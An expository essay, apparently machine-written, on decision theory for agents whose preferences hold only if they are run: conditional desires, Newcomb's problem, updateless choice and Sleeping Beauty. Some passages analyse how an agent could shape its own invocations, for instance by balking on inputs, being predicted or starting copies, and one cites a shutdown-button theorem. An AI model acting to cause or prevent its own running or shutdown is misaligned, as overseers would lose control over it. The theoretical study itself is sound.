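# Decision theory for agents whose preferences hold only if they are run

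## What it means to have preferences only if you are run

A conditional preference is a preference that applies only if a stated condition holds. For example, a traveller may prefer the window seat if she flies, but this gives her no reason to fly or to stay at home. For some agents, real or imagined, the condition is that the agent itself is run. Here "run" covers waking a sleeper, calling a program on an input, switching on a machine, and using a model whose outputs feed into its own training. Such an agent cares how things turn out when it runs and has, or seems to have, no preferences about what happens when it doesn't.

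The choices of an agent like this can change which occasions it runs on, and so how well things go on those occasions. This may give it a reason to influence when, where and on what inputs it runs, even though a preference that presupposes running seems unable to provide a reason to run. Whether there is such a reason depends on how one turns "only if run" into a rule of choice, which decision theory the agent follows, and who or what decides where it runs.

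An invocation is one occasion on which the agent runs, such as an awakening, a call on an input, or an episode of training. Its context is the situation the agent is in or the input it receives. A policy is a rule that specifies what the agent does on each input it might receive.

### Desires conditional on being alive

The philosopher Bernard Williams distinguished desires that are conditional on being alive from categorical desires, which are not. He held that death is bad for people because it frustrates their desires, but that it does not frustrate the conditional ones. Gorman (2016) gives the example of someone who wants to go on wearing youthful clothes if she lives into her nineties. Her desire may be sincere, but it gives her no reason to live that long, just as wanting to eat when hungry gives her no reason to stay alive. A wish to finish a book is categorical and does give the writer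 a reason to stay alive, because death would leave the book unfinished.

Kris McDaniel and Ben Bradley argue in "Desires" (2008) that a desire relates a person to two propositions, an object and a condition. The blog post *Desires with Presuppositions* (2008) illustrates their view with a man who wants an ice cream later if he still feels like one. Later he does not feel like one and gets none. On their view, his desire was cancelled, neither satisfied nor frustrated, just as a conditional bet is called off when its condition fails.

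Some desires with an "if" in them are really unconditional. The post argues that someone who wants tea on condition that there is sugar has an unconditional desire for tea with sugar, because a lack of sugar thwarts the desire rather than cancelling it. The test is whether going without is in some sense bad from the person's own point of view. By the same test, a program has a categorical desire to be called if it treats every hour without a call as a loss, whatever its designers wrote in the specification.

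It is harder to say how a cancelled desire compares with a satisfied one. Someone who craves chocolate may prefer eating it to going without, but that preference does not settle how either outcome compares with having no craving. One commenter on the post suggests that a conditional desire may include a preference for satisfaction over cancellation. If so, the agent would have reason to seek out the condition whenever it expected to do well there, and conditional desires would be much closer to categorical ones. The analogy with betting supports this suggestion. A bettor is sorry to see a favourable bet called off because the returned stake and the expected winnings are both money, so she can compare them. But an agent that cares only if it is run may have no common measure for comparing a satisfied desire with a cancelled one.

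### Adding a constant to every run

An agent's preferences among worlds in which it runs don't determine how it compares those worlds with not being run. Let u be the utility the agent assigns to each way things could go while it runs, and let k be the value of not being run. Suppose we add a constant b, positive or negative, to u and leave k unchanged. If X and Y are gambles whose outcomes all lie in worlds where the agent runs, their expected utilities become E[X] + b and E[Y] + b, so the agent's preference between them stays the same. But the agent prefers X to not being run only if E[X] + b is greater than k, and a sufficiently negative b makes it prefer not being run.

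Suppose one run is worth 10 to the agent, another is worth 2, and not being run is worth 0. The agent prefers either run to not being run. Adding b = −12 to the value of each run makes them worth −2 and −10. The agent still prefers the first run to the second by 8, but it would now rather not be run at all. Its preferences on condition that it is run are the same in both cases, so they are incomplete because they do not settle how being run compares with not being run.

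In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) study AIXI, a mathematical idealisation of an agent that learns any computable environment and maximises its total reward. The probabilities that AIXI's model assigns to the next observation may sum to less than 1. Martin, Everitt and Hutter interpret the shortfall as the chance that the agent dies and receives no further observations. They prove that, for a reward-maximiser, death is equivalent to entering a state in which the reward is 0 for ever, because the missing terms add nothing to the total. An agent of this family that already knows its environment therefore avoids certain death if rewards lie between 0 and 1, and seeks it if rewards lie between −1 and 0. In ordinary reinforcement learning, where the probabilities sum to 1, such a shift in the reward scale would leave behaviour unchanged.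 The agents in the theorem are uncomputable, but any system that adds up rewards until it stops is sensitive in the same way to where zero lies on the reward scale.

Decision theorists have run into the missing constant in two other places. One is the theory of conditional desirability. Richard Jeffrey assigned each proposition A a desirability V(A), the average utility of the worlds in which A is true, weighted by their probability given A. Richard Bradley (no relation to the Bradley of "Desires" is implied), whose work on the subject includes *Conditional Desirability* (1999), measures the desirability of A given R as

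V(A | R) = V(A and R) − V(R).

Let R be the proposition that the agent is run. Adding b to every world where R is true raises both terms by b, so their difference stays the same. Conditional desirability therefore keeps exactly the part of the agent's preferences that the arithmetic above leaves fixed. It also follows that V(R | R) = V(R) − V(R) = 0. On the supposition that the agent is run, being run is neither good nor bad news, so conditional desirability cannot give the agent a reason to bring it about.

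The other place is the economics of state-dependent utility, where the value of a payoff depends on the state in which one receives it. For example, money is worth a different amount to a person in sickness than in health. The expected utility of a bet f is the sum, over states s, of p(s) · u(f(s), s). Adding a separate constant β(s) to utility in each state changes the total by the sum of p(s) · β(s). As long as the bets do not alter the probabilities, this change is the same for every bet, so the constants do not affect which bets a person chooses. *Expected Utility in 3D* (Baccelli 2021) gives the general form of the transformation, with a separate constant and a separate scale for each state.

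The economist Jacques Drèze describes a sailor about to cross from Bermuda to the Azores with a storm building. The crossing may be safe, or the storm may cause minor damage or dismast the boat. The sailor's bets on these three states show how much he values extra money in each, but they don't separate his probabilities from his utilities, and they leave the zero point of utility in each state undetermined. The sailor can also decide whether to take on a volunteer crew. A crew makes dismasting less likely and minor damage more likely but has no effect on whether the storm comes, so this decision depends on how bad dismasting is compared with minor damage. Drèze shows that choices made when actions or new information change the probabilities help to recover what the bets leave undetermined, although recovering all of it requires a demanding condition.

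*State-dependent utility and decision theory* (Dreze and Rustichini, 2000) applies the theory to life insurance and to safety, and these two cases are a good parallel to being run or not. A buyer of life insurance takes her chance of dying as given and moves money between the state in which she lives and the state in which she dies, so she does not need to know how much worse it is to be dead. A buyer of a safer car does need to know this, because she is changing her chance of dying. An agent that only decides what to do in each context is like the insurance buyer and can ignore the constant b, but an agent that can affect whether it runs is like the car buyer and has to take b into account.

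Drèze and Rustichini have held that an observer can use a decision-maker's choices to identify their beliefs separately from their state-dependent utilities only if the decision-maker can influence which state occurs. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, argues that such influence is not necessary. This dispute about inferring beliefs does not affect the point about the constants, which matter to a choice only if the choice changes the probabilities.

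### Four rules of choice

There are at least four answers to how an agent should choose if its preferences leave this comparison open. Let p(π) be the probability that the agent is run if it has policy π, and let E[u | run, π] be its expected utility given that it is run and has policy π.

The fixed-value rule gives every outcome in which the agent is not run the same constant value k, and then maximises expected utility:

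F(π) = p(π) · E[u | run, π] + (1 − p(π)) · k.

Martin and colleagues' agents follow this rule with k = 0. The rule is simple and complete, but its answer depends on k, which the conditional preferences do not determine. Adding b to the value of every run affects choice in the same way as subtracting b from k.

The conditional-average rule drops the second term and the probability:

C(π) = E[u | run, π].

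Adding b to the value of every run raises C(π) by b for every policy and changes no comparison, so the rule needs no invented constant. If no available policy affects p, the two rules rank policies in the same order. Their rankings can differ once a policy can change the chance of being run, because the conditional average ignores how small that chance becomes. Suppose that a context worth 10 comes up once in a thousand times and a context worth 9.9 comes up the rest of the time. A policy that keeps the agent from ever running in the 9.9 context raises the average from 9.9001 to 10, but the agent then almost never runs. The rule ranks this policy higher, which is odd for a rule meant to express indifference to being run.

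Under the difference rule the agent maximises utility minus the utility expected if it had not been switched on:

D(π) = E[u | on, π] − E[u | off, π].

Here u must measure how the world goes and be defined whether or not the agent exists, with the world without the agent as the zero point. A commenter on *Acausal trade barriers*, the post the rule comes from, describes it as a change from valuing "how much of X" to valuing one's positive impact on X. The policy π also appears in the second term because other parties may respond to what the agent would do even in worlds where nobody switches it on, and benefits that occur in both cases cancel out.

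The no-ranking rule ranks two outcomes only if both meet the condition. One way to extend it to uncertain prospects is to count policy π as better than π′ only if F(π) is greater than F(π′) for every value of k. When both policies give the same chance of being run, k cancels and they can be ranked. When the chances differ, a large enough k favours the policy with the lower chance and a low enough k favours the other, so neither is better. Interest in such a rule comes partly from work on AI shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) restates Elliott Thornley's theorem that, under fairly standard assumptions, an agent that prefers its prospects with the shutdown button unpressed to those with it pressed, or the reverse, will reliably act to prevent or cause the press. The theorem doesn't apply to an agent without such a preference. One variant of the no-ranking idea compares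 only runs of equal length.

### The caller

A small example shows how the rules differ. A program can be called on input A, where its work is worth 10, or on input B, where it is worth 2. Each input has probability 1/2. The program may serve on both inputs, or it may serve on A and balk on B, returning without doing the work. The caller can predict what the program would do, and never calls it on B if it would balk there, since the call would be pointless.

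Serving everywhere has an expected value of 1/2 · 10 + 1/2 · 2 = 6. Balking gives 10 half the time, and the other half the program isn't run. For the difference rule, let m be the value of the caller's request when no program handles it.

| Rule | Serve on both | Balk on B | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-value | 6 | 5 + k/2 | balking if k > 2, serving if k < 2 |
| Conditional-average | 6 | 10 | balking |
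| Difference | 6 − m | 5 − m/2 | balking if m > 2, serving if m < 2 |
| No-ranking | none | none | neither |

Under the fixed-value rule, the program has reason to stay out of B only if not being run is better than the run it would get there. This condition is sensible enough, but it depends on k, which the program's preferences do not provide. If k stays at 0 and the value of every run falls by 5, serving is worth 1 and balking is worth 2.5. This reverses the ordering, although the program's preferences between runs have not changed. Under the conditional-average rule, the program avoids B whenever A is better, however good B is in absolute terms. The difference rule behaves like the fixed-value rule with k set to m, so the program balks only where the world would do better without its help.

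Callers make mistakes. Suppose the caller predicts correctly nine times out of ten on input B, and a program achieves 0 if it is called on B and balks. Under the fixed-value rule, serving now gives 5.9 + 0.05k and balking gives 5 + 0.45k, so balking wins if k is above 2.25. If the caller is right six times out of ten, the threshold is 6. If the caller guesses, there is no threshold, because balking no longer affects where the program runs. The conditional averages are less sensitive to these mistakes. With a caller who is right nine times out of ten, they are about 9.1 for balking and 6.2 for serving.

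### Newcomb's problem and three theories of choice

All of this assumes that the program may count the caller's prediction among the consequences of its policy. Whether an agent may do so has long been disputed, and the standard test case is Newcomb's problem. An agent faces a transparent box that holds a thousand dollars and an opaque box that holds either a million dollars or nothing. The agent can take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor that was right in 99% of past cases has already put the million in the opaque box if and only if it predicted that the agent would take only that box.

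Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that one should choose the act with the best expected effects. The agent cannot affect what is already in the box, and taking both boxes adds a thousand dollars whatever it contains, so an agent that follows CDT takes both. Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that one should choose the act that would be the best news about how things turn out. Taking only the one box is strong evidence that it is full, so this act has an expected value of 0.99 · 1,000,000 = $990,000, against 0.01 · 1,000,000 + 1,000 = $11,000 for taking both. In *Three kinds of preference*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes the contrast in terms of preference. An agent prefers X causally if things would be better if X were the case, and evidentially if things are better if X is the case.

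MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, write the two theories as

CDT: maximise E[U | do(D = d), obs]

EDT: maximise E[U | D = d, obs]

where D is the decision and obs is what the agent has observed. The "do" marks an intervention. It sets the act from outside and leaves everything causally upstream, including the prediction, as it was. Without it, the act counts as evidence about its own causes.

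Defenders of EDT point out that people who follow it nearly always leave Newcomb's problem as millionaires, while people who follow CDT almost never do. As a case against EDT, *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2018) discusses a parasite that makes its hosts fond of cats. Stroking a kitten is pleasant and does not cause infection, but it is evidence of infection, so an agent that follows EDT leaves the kitten alone. Philosophers have not settled the matter. In a 2009 survey cited in the paper, 31.4% favoured taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem and 21.3% favoured taking one.

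A third approach, updateless choice, changes when the agent decides. Before seeing any input, the agent picks the policy that looks best, and it then follows that policy whatever it sees. This leads to a different choice from CDT and EDT when both boxes are transparent and the predictor fills the second box if and only if it predicts that the agent, on seeing it full, would take it alone. An agent that sees the million learns nothing more about the box from its own choice, so CDT and EDT agents both take the two boxes. The predictor foresees this, so they mostly find the second box empty and average about $11,000. An agent committed in advance to taking only the second box whenever it is full averages about $990,000. An updateless agent acts as it would have wished to commit itself to act, even if it never had the chance to commit. In MacDermott and colleagues' notation, updateless choice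 replaces the decision D with the policy and removes obs from the formula.

An updateless agent can evaluate policies either by their effects or by the evidence they give. In a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy, an updateless agent that counts only physical effects still defects, while an updateless evidential agent cooperates because its policy is evidence of the copy's policy.

### After the program has read its input

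The caller example has the same structure as the transparent boxes, and what the program chooses depends heavily on how much information it has when it decides. Suppose it follows the fixed-value rule with k = 0. The best plan in advance is then to serve on both inputs, which yields 6 rather than 5.

When the program is running but has not yet read the input, it knows that it was called. An evidential reasoner conditions on being run, so the value k drops out of its calculation, because not being run is no longer possible. If it balks on B, the fact that it is running means that the input is A, which is worth 10. If it serves on both, the two inputs are equally likely, for an average of 6. It therefore chooses to balk on B. The program has arrived at the conditional-average rule by ordinary evidential reasoning, from a utility function under which balking was the worse plan. A causal reasoner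 in the same position takes the input as already fixed. Balking cannot turn a B into an A, and it forgoes 2 if the input is B, so the causal reasoner serves.

One step later the program reads the input and finds that it is B. Serving achieves 2 and balking achieves 0. CDT and EDT both lead it to serve, whatever the value of k, because it has already been called. The evidential program, which was going to balk before it read the input, now serves. A good caller would have foreseen that too, so the resolution to balk does not prevent B unless something binds the program to it.

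An updateless program is bound in the relevant way. If k is 3, balking is the better policy (6.5 against 6), and the program balks on B even after it has been given B. With a perfect caller it loses nothing by this, because a program that would balk on B is never given B. With a fallible caller it sometimes loses 2, and a critic can fairly ask why the program should give up a certain gain for the sake of a call that has already been made. The defender answers, as with the transparent boxes, that programs with this policy do better on average, by the measure that the program itself applied before it read anything.

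The example is coherent only if the caller predicts what the program would do if called on B, rather than whether it will actually balk. If the program would balk on B, nobody calls it there, so it never actually balks. MacDermott and colleagues make the general point that an accurate prediction should depend on the agent's decision rule, since predicting the act alone can lead to contradiction when the agent sees the prediction first.

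### Not knowing which run this is

A running program that has not read its input may also be uncertain about which run it is. If the caller runs it on A on one machine and on B on another, the program may know every fact about the set-up and still not know which run is its own. If the caller instead flips a coin and calls it on A or on B, its uncertainty is about what the world is like. A self-locating belief is a belief about which person, time or invocation one is. *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (Elga 2000) opens by distinguishing such beliefs from beliefs about what the world is like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* retells John Perry's story of an amnesiac lost in the Stanford library, who reads his own biography and a detailed account of the building without learning that he is the man described or that he is standing there.

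There are two well-known ways to assign probabilities when possible worlds contain different numbers of runs. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), one reasons as if one were randomly chosen from the observers in the actual world, so a world's prior probability is multiplied by the fraction of its observers who are in one's situation. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), one weights each possible world by the number of its observers who are in one's situation. Alexander Pruss describes the difference as a random choice from actual persons under SSA and from possible persons under SIA.

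Suppose the caller flips a fair coin and calls the program once on A if it lands heads, or nine times on B if it lands tails. The program keeps no memory between calls, serves on every input, and is the only observer. When it finds itself running, the probability of heads is 1/2 under SSA, since all observers in either world are in its situation, and 1/10 under SIA. The expected value of the current run is 6 under SSA and 2.8 under SIA. Neither assumption makes a world more probable merely because it contains more observers of some other kind, and both rule out worlds in which the program does not run. How the program should bet when a single decision repeats nine times is a further problem, usually studied through the Sleeping Beauty case.

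### Three routes of influence

An agent can affect its own invocations by causing later calls, by being predicted, or by changing the number of its copies. This influence can be partial. *Moral Hazard, the Savage Framework, and State-Dependent Utility* (Baccelli 2019) contrasts a manager who can decide whether her own employee is promoted with one whose recommendation to a colleague can only move the chance of promotion to between 1/4 and 3/4. Even partial influence is enough to bring k into the calculation.

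Causing later calls is the most ordinary of the three routes. Suppose that serving on B today leads the caller to bring another B tomorrow, while balking leads the caller to bring an A. Over the two days, serving yields 2 + 2 and balking yields 0 + 10. CDT and EDT both lead the program to balk, even after it has read the input, because balking causes the future benefit. This route requires the program's preferences to extend beyond the current call. If the program cares only about the call it is handling, it gives tomorrow's A no weight and serves.

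A caller may decide whether to run a program by predicting what it would do, using a model of the program or its source code. If the caller makes the prediction after the program settles its policy, the policy causes the prediction, and CDT can take that effect into account. If the prediction has already been made, CDT ignores the link between policy and prediction, EDT counts it until the program's observations make the evidence redundant, and updateless choice, evaluated evidentially, always counts it. Everitt and colleagues observe that an AI's predictor may well have its source code, and that when the stakes are high enough, the predictor need not be much better than random. In Newcomb's problem, for example, EDT favours one box when the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05%.

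Changing the number of copies is a different case, because the agent affects how many runs there are as well as what they are like. Say a program gets 10 from its only run and can start a second copy that would get 2. If it adds up the values of its runs and counts a missing run as 0, the copy raises the total from 10 to 12. If it averages over its runs, the copy lowers the average from 10 to 6. If it adds up the values but counts a missing run as k, the copy is worth starting only if k is less than 2, the same threshold as in the caller example. Copies also change what the agent should believe about its own location, under SIA or SSA. On the evidential view, each copy's choice is also evidence about what the others do, because they share a policy.

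## Sleeping Beauty: how to count several awakenings

The Sleeping Beauty problem is a smaller version of the case in which a program runs once on heads and nine times on tails. Researchers put a volunteer, Beauty, to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday. After each awakening they give her a drug that resets her beliefs to what they were on Sunday, so she can't tell one awakening from another. She knows all this in advance. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

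The coin determines how many times Beauty wakes, and she cannot change that number. She wakes at least once either way, so the value k of never running, which decided the caller example, does not matter here. The difficulty is how to count several runs of one agent.

### One third or one half

Elga argued that Beauty's credence in heads should be 1/3 when she wakes. She may be in one of three situations: Monday after heads, Monday after tails, or Tuesday after tails. If she learned that the coin had landed tails, she would have no reason to favour Monday over Tuesday, since the two awakenings feel the same and the same facts about the world hold in both. If she learned instead that it was Monday, her credence in heads should be 1/2, because the researchers need the result only for Tuesday and could just as well toss the fair coin on Monday night. So all three situations are equally likely,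 and heads has probability 1/3. This matches the long-run frequency: if the researchers repeat the experiment many times, about a third of awakenings follow heads.

David Lewis replied in 2001 that the answer is 1/2. Beauty knew on Sunday that she would wake at least once, so waking gives her no new information about the coin. Her credence in heads stays at 1/2, and each of the tails awakenings gets 1/4. But if she then learns that it is Monday and updates in the ordinary way, her credence in heads rises to 1/2 ÷ 3/4 = 2/3, even if the toss is still to come. Lewis accepted this result, but other halfers, known as double halfers, keep the credence at 1/2 before and after she learns the day, and give up the ordinary updating rule for evidence about one's own location.

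Thirders must also accept an odd consequence. On Sunday Beauty's credence in heads is 1/2, but she is certain that on Monday it will be 1/3, even though she will have learned nothing about the world and made no mistake. This violates Bas van Fraassen's Reflection principle, under which people should adopt now any credence they know they will later hold rationally. Elga takes the case as a counterexample to the principle. In his account, Beauty's credence changes because her location in time has become relevant to whether the coin landed heads. Heads has probability 1/2 if today is Monday and 0 if it is Tuesday, and her credence is a weighted average of the two.

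Briggs (2009), in *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony*, turns the two answers into general rules. Let Cr(W) be the probability of a possible world W on impersonal evidence alone, and let N(W) be the number of awakenings in W that Beauty might now be in. The Halfer Rule leaves Cr(W) unchanged. The Thirder Rule, like the self-indication assumption (SIA), multiplies Cr(W) by N(W) and rescales the results to sum to 1.

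### A bet at every awakening

What Beauty should do depends on her decision theory as well as her credences. Suppose that at every awakening the researchers offer her a coupon at price x that pays 1 if the coin landed tails. If she follows causal decision theory (CDT), she treats her choice at any other awakening as fixed. Buying now does not change what she gains or loses there, so she considers only the current coupon.

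If she follows evidential decision theory (EDT), she notes that she has the same information and decides the same way at both tails awakenings. Buying now is therefore evidence that she buys both times if the coin landed tails, so she counts a gain of 2(1 − x) in that case. If the coin landed heads, she buys only once and loses x.

| Beauty | Expected gain from buying | Buys if x is below |
|---|---|---|
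| CDT thirder | 2/3 · (1 − x) − 1/3 · x | 2/3 |
| CDT halfer | 1/2 · (1 − x) − 1/2 · x | 1/2 |
| EDT thirder | 2/3 · 2(1 − x) − 1/3 · x | 4/5 |
| EDT halfer | 1/2 · 2(1 − x) − 1/2 · x | 2/3 |

At each awakening, Beauty can pay x for a bet that returns 1 if the coin landed tails. On Sunday, a plan to buy at every awakening has expected value 1/2 · 2(1 − x) − 1/2 · x = 1 − 3x/2, so it is worth adopting at any price below 2/3. The CDT thirder and the EDT halfer both act on this plan because they both account for the two purchases that follow tails. The thirder does this by giving tails twice the probability of heads, and the halfer by counting the payoff from both purchases.

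The EDT thirder counts the extra tails awakening twice, once in her credence and once in her payoff. If a bet that pays 1 on tails is offered at each awakening for 0.75, she expects to gain about 0.08 by buying, although buying every time loses an average of 0.125 per experiment. The CDT halfer counts the extra awakening in neither place. At a price of 0.60 she refuses the bet, even though buying every time would gain an average of 0.10 per experiment.

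### Sure losses

A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent accepts one by one but that together lose money however things turn out. Several philosophers have tried to settle the Sleeping Beauty problem by constructing one. The bets must not exploit information that Beauty lacks. For example, a bookie can appear to trap a thirder by offering her a bet only on Monday, but if she knows his scheme, she can infer from the offer that it is Monday. Her credence in heads then goes back to 1/2 and she declines. In Christopher Hitchcock's solution, the bookie takes the same drug as Beauty and sleeps and wakes on the same schedule, so he has to offer the same bet each time they wake.

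Hitchcock's own Dutch book targets halfers. On Sunday, Beauty is offered a bet that wins 15 on tails and loses 15 on heads. At each awakening, she is offered one that wins 10 on heads and loses 10 on tails. A CDT halfer finds each bet fair, so a tiny bonus on each makes her strictly prefer to accept them all. Ignoring the bonuses, she then ends up with −15 + 10 = −5 after heads and 15 − 20 = −5 after tails. An EDT halfer values the waking bet at 1/2 · 10 − 1/2 · 20 = −5 and refuses it, a point Frank Arntzenius had anticipated.

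Briggs constructs a matching book against EDT thirders. The Sunday bet now wins 15 on heads and loses 15 on tails, and the waking bet loses 20 on heads and wins 5 on tails. An EDT thirder values the waking bet at 2/3 · 10 − 1/3 · 20 = 0, so she accepts it with the bonus. She again loses 5 whether the coin lands heads or tails.

Briggs also proves that CDT thirders and EDT halfers are safe from such Dutch books. If X(W) is the payoff of one bet in world W, and N(W) is the number of awakenings there, both accept the bet exactly when the sum of Cr(W) · N(W) · X(W) over all worlds is positive. An ordinary bettor would treat a single bet with payoff N(W) · X(W) the same way, and an earlier theorem by Paul Teller shows that ordinary bettors who update properly can't be Dutch-booked. The proof assumes that Beauty chooses alike at awakenings she can't tell apart, that accepting a bet is no evidence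 about the coin, and that a bet has no effects beyond its payoff. Briggs concludes that the right credence depends on which decision theory is right, with thirding suited to CDT and halfing to EDT.

Halfers can therefore reject CDT. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) does so in response to Hitchcock's Dutch book argument, arguing that CDT is unsuitable for the problem because a causal reasoner allows that she might choose anything on the other day.

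In *Sleeping Kelly*, Abramowitz (2025) objects to how these arguments value bets. They assume that Beauty maximises expected money. If she can bet any fraction of her wealth on tails at even odds, she will then stake everything at every awakening. Heads leaves her with nothing, so she eventually goes bankrupt if she repeats the experiment. Abramowitz instead has her maximise the long-run growth of her wealth, a policy known as the Kelly criterion. If she stakes a fraction b on tails at each awakening, heads multiplies her wealth by 1 − b and tails by (1 + b)². Growth is highest at b = 1/3. She gets this figure on Sunday if she gives each side a probability of 1/2, and also on waking if she gives tails a probability of 2/3 and considers one bet at a time.

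Abramowitz proves that a thirder who accepts only bets that increase her growth rate is safe from Dutch books, while a halfer is not. But his halfer evaluates each waking bet on its own, as a causal reasoner would. A halfer who counts both tails bets maximises 1/2 · log(1 − b) + 1/2 · 2 · log(1 + b), which also peaks at b = 1/3. So maximising growth instead of money does not change Briggs's pairings.

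### Rooms of different colours

The safety of EDT halfers depends on Beauty having exactly the same information whenever she wakes. Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, removes that condition. In his variant Beauty always wakes twice, with no memory on Tuesday of Monday, and the rooms have colours. One fair coin makes Monday's room white or black. Another makes Tuesday's room either grey or the opposite of Monday's colour. The bookie offers her two kinds of bet:

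- Before the experiment, a bet that costs 20 and pays 42 if the second coin came up grey.
- In every white or black room, but never in a grey one, a bet that costs 24 and pays 33 if the second coin came up "opposite".

A Beauty who accepts everything loses 2 however the coin lands. If it comes up grey, she pays 20 + 24 = 44 and receives 42. If it comes up "opposite", she pays 20 + 48 = 68 and receives 66.

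The early bet is good for anyone, since its expected payout is 21. Now suppose she wakes in a white room. Three sequences of rooms remain possible: white then grey, white then black, and black then white. Each contains one white awakening, so halfers and thirders both give each sequence a probability of 1/3. The probability of "opposite" is therefore 2/3. A causal reasoner declines the room bet because its expected payout, 2/3 · 33 = 22, is less than its price.

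An evidential reasoner expects to act the same way in a black room as in a white one, because nothing in the set-up distinguishes them. If she accepts now, she believes that she accepts twice if the coin came up "opposite", and gains 2 · 9 = 18. If it came up grey, she loses 24. Her expected gain is 2/3 · 18 − 1/3 · 24 = 4, so she accepts, and by the same reasoning she accepts in a black room. She has then accepted every bet in the book, whichever answer she gives to the original problem.

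A plan to accept the room bets has an expected value of 1/2 · 18 − 1/2 · 24 = −3. In a white room she counts the benefits of accepting in black rooms, but she has already ruled out black then grey, the sequence in which accepting in a black room loses money. An updateless agent, which picks its policy before it sees any colour, includes that sequence and refuses the bets. The program in the caller example made a similar mistake when it conditioned on having been called and ignored the case in which it never ran.

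The argument assumes that a choice in one room is evidence about a choice in a different but symmetrical one. An evidential reasoner could avoid the Dutch book by denying this. Conitzer replies that it would be strange to see someone treat the person on her left kindly and draw no conclusion about how she treats people on her right. He adds that the Dutch book needs to work only in some version of the story, and one can stipulate that a brain scan has shown that colour does not affect Beauty's decisions. The Dutch book also works if she is only 99% confident that she would choose the same way in both rooms.

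Conitzer then removes the amnesia by using two psychological twins with a shared bank account, each of whom wakes only for rooms of her own colour. Together they lose 2 in the same way. He is more cautious here, because it is less clear that a joint loss shows either twin to be irrational.

### When choices at an awakening match the best plan

A Dutch book is an extreme case of a more common failure, in which choices that look best at each awakening add up to less than the best plan would have achieved. A companion paper, *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (Conitzer, 2015), proves that CDT thirders always achieve the best expected total in what it calls additive games, whereas CDT halfers sometimes do not. A game is additive if the payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each awakening and Beauty's actions change neither the number of her awakenings nor what she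 knows at later ones.

Outside additive games, CDT can fail even where nobody disputes the credences. In Conitzer's example, which has no coin toss, Beauty wakes three times, can't tell the awakenings apart, and presses Left or Right each time. She receives 200 if she never presses Right, 300 if she presses it once, nothing if she presses it twice and 100 if she presses it three times. Suppose she is sure that she presses the same button on the other two awakenings. Pressing Right now then raises her payoff in either case, from 200 to 300 if she presses Left on the other two and from 0 to 100 if she presses Right on them. Under CDT she therefore presses Right every time and receives 100, although always pressing Left would have earned her 200.

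An example from Conitzer weakens arguments that judge a credence by how much Beauty earns by acting on it. Conitzer adds a biased coin to the game. With 99% probability the game is unchanged, and otherwise Beauty receives 100 for every press of Left. A Beauty who wrongly thinks the second case is 99% likely presses Left and earns more than one who gets the odds right.

In *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) study the relation between plans and choices more generally. They compare the best advance plan with two kinds of equilibrium, one for CDT with a generalised form of thirding and one for EDT with a generalised form of double halving. They translate all three into the problem of maximising a polynomial whose variables are the probabilities of each action. The best plan is the global maximum. An EDT equilibrium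 is a point that cannot be improved by changing the probabilities for one state of information, and a CDT equilibrium is a point that satisfies the usual first-order conditions for a maximum. The best plan is an equilibrium of both kinds, so an agent who has adopted it has no reason to depart from it on waking, but other plans can also be equilibria of both kinds.

In the three-awakenings game, let p be the probability of pressing Right each time. The expected payoff is

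200(1 − p)³ + 900p(1 − p)² + 100p³.

The expected payoff is highest, at about 221, when Beauty presses Right with probability p ≈ 0.15, so occasionally pressing Right at random beats always pressing Left. CDT supports this plan once Beauty expects to follow it, but it equally supports p = 1, which yields only 100. Beauty has the same information at all three awakenings, so changing p changes the whole plan, and EDT therefore supports only the best plan.

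One can also try to repair CDT by changing what the agent believes about her location. In Newcomb's problem, she may be a simulation that the predictor is running to make its prediction. If so, taking one box causes the predictor to put the million in the real box. Provided the simulated agent cares about the real one's money, a causal reasoner will prefer one box if she gives this possibility more than about one chance in a thousand. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) studies generalisations of this approach.

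### Deciding without self-locating probabilities

Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, proposes leaving out the disputed credences. Because Beauty makes the same choice at every awakening, his theory selects the common choice with the highest expected utility, calculated from the ordinary probability of the coin and her utility function. For identical Beauties this is updateless choice, and Armstrong describes his theory as a version of updateless choice for such cases.

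The result depends on how she values several awakenings. In the coupon example, a Beauty who adds up the gains of all her awakenings values the purchase at 1/2 · 2(1 − x) − 1/2 · x and buys at prices below 2/3, as a thirder who follows CDT would. If she instead averages over the awakenings in each world, two gains of 1 − x count as one. The purchase is then worth 1/2 · (1 − x) − 1/2 · x, and she buys at prices below 1/2, as a halfer who follows CDT would.

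The average also depends on whose welfare it includes. If she includes one bystander, her limit rises from 1/2 to 4/7. With ten bystanders it is 11/17, or about 0.65, and with a large population it approaches 2/3. SSA similarly depends on its reference class, the set of observers it counts, and enlarging that class brings its results closer to those of SIA.

Selfish agents are harder to classify. Armstrong considers a variant in which the coin decides whether one or two people are created. An agent who cares only about her own body places no value on a heads world where the other person exists instead, so she buys at prices below 2/3. If she cares about whoever is psychologically identical to her in the heads world, but only about herself when both exist, she buys at prices below 1/2.

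These results depend on Beauty treating the choices as linked. Armstrong calls a belief about such a link self-confirming if the agents who hold it make it true by acting on it. Identical Beauties can make "we will both choose alike" true in this way, but not "we will choose differently." Causal reasoners will object that this relies on EDT after all. Armstrong answers that even a causal reasoner would want her future selves to choose this way, and would commit them to it on Sunday if she could. He does not claim that the theory is uniquely rational. Agents who differ would also need a way to divide the gains from cooperation.

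On this view, the Dutch-book arguments for thirding assume that losses on Monday and Tuesday add up. That assumption is natural for money in one bank account but less obvious for an agent that cares about things only while it is awake.

### Would Beauty want more awakenings?

So far the coin has determined how often Beauty wakes. In a version without the coin, she wakes on Monday and Tuesday, and the first awakening is worth 10 to her and the second is worth 2. The researchers could add a third awakening on Wednesday.

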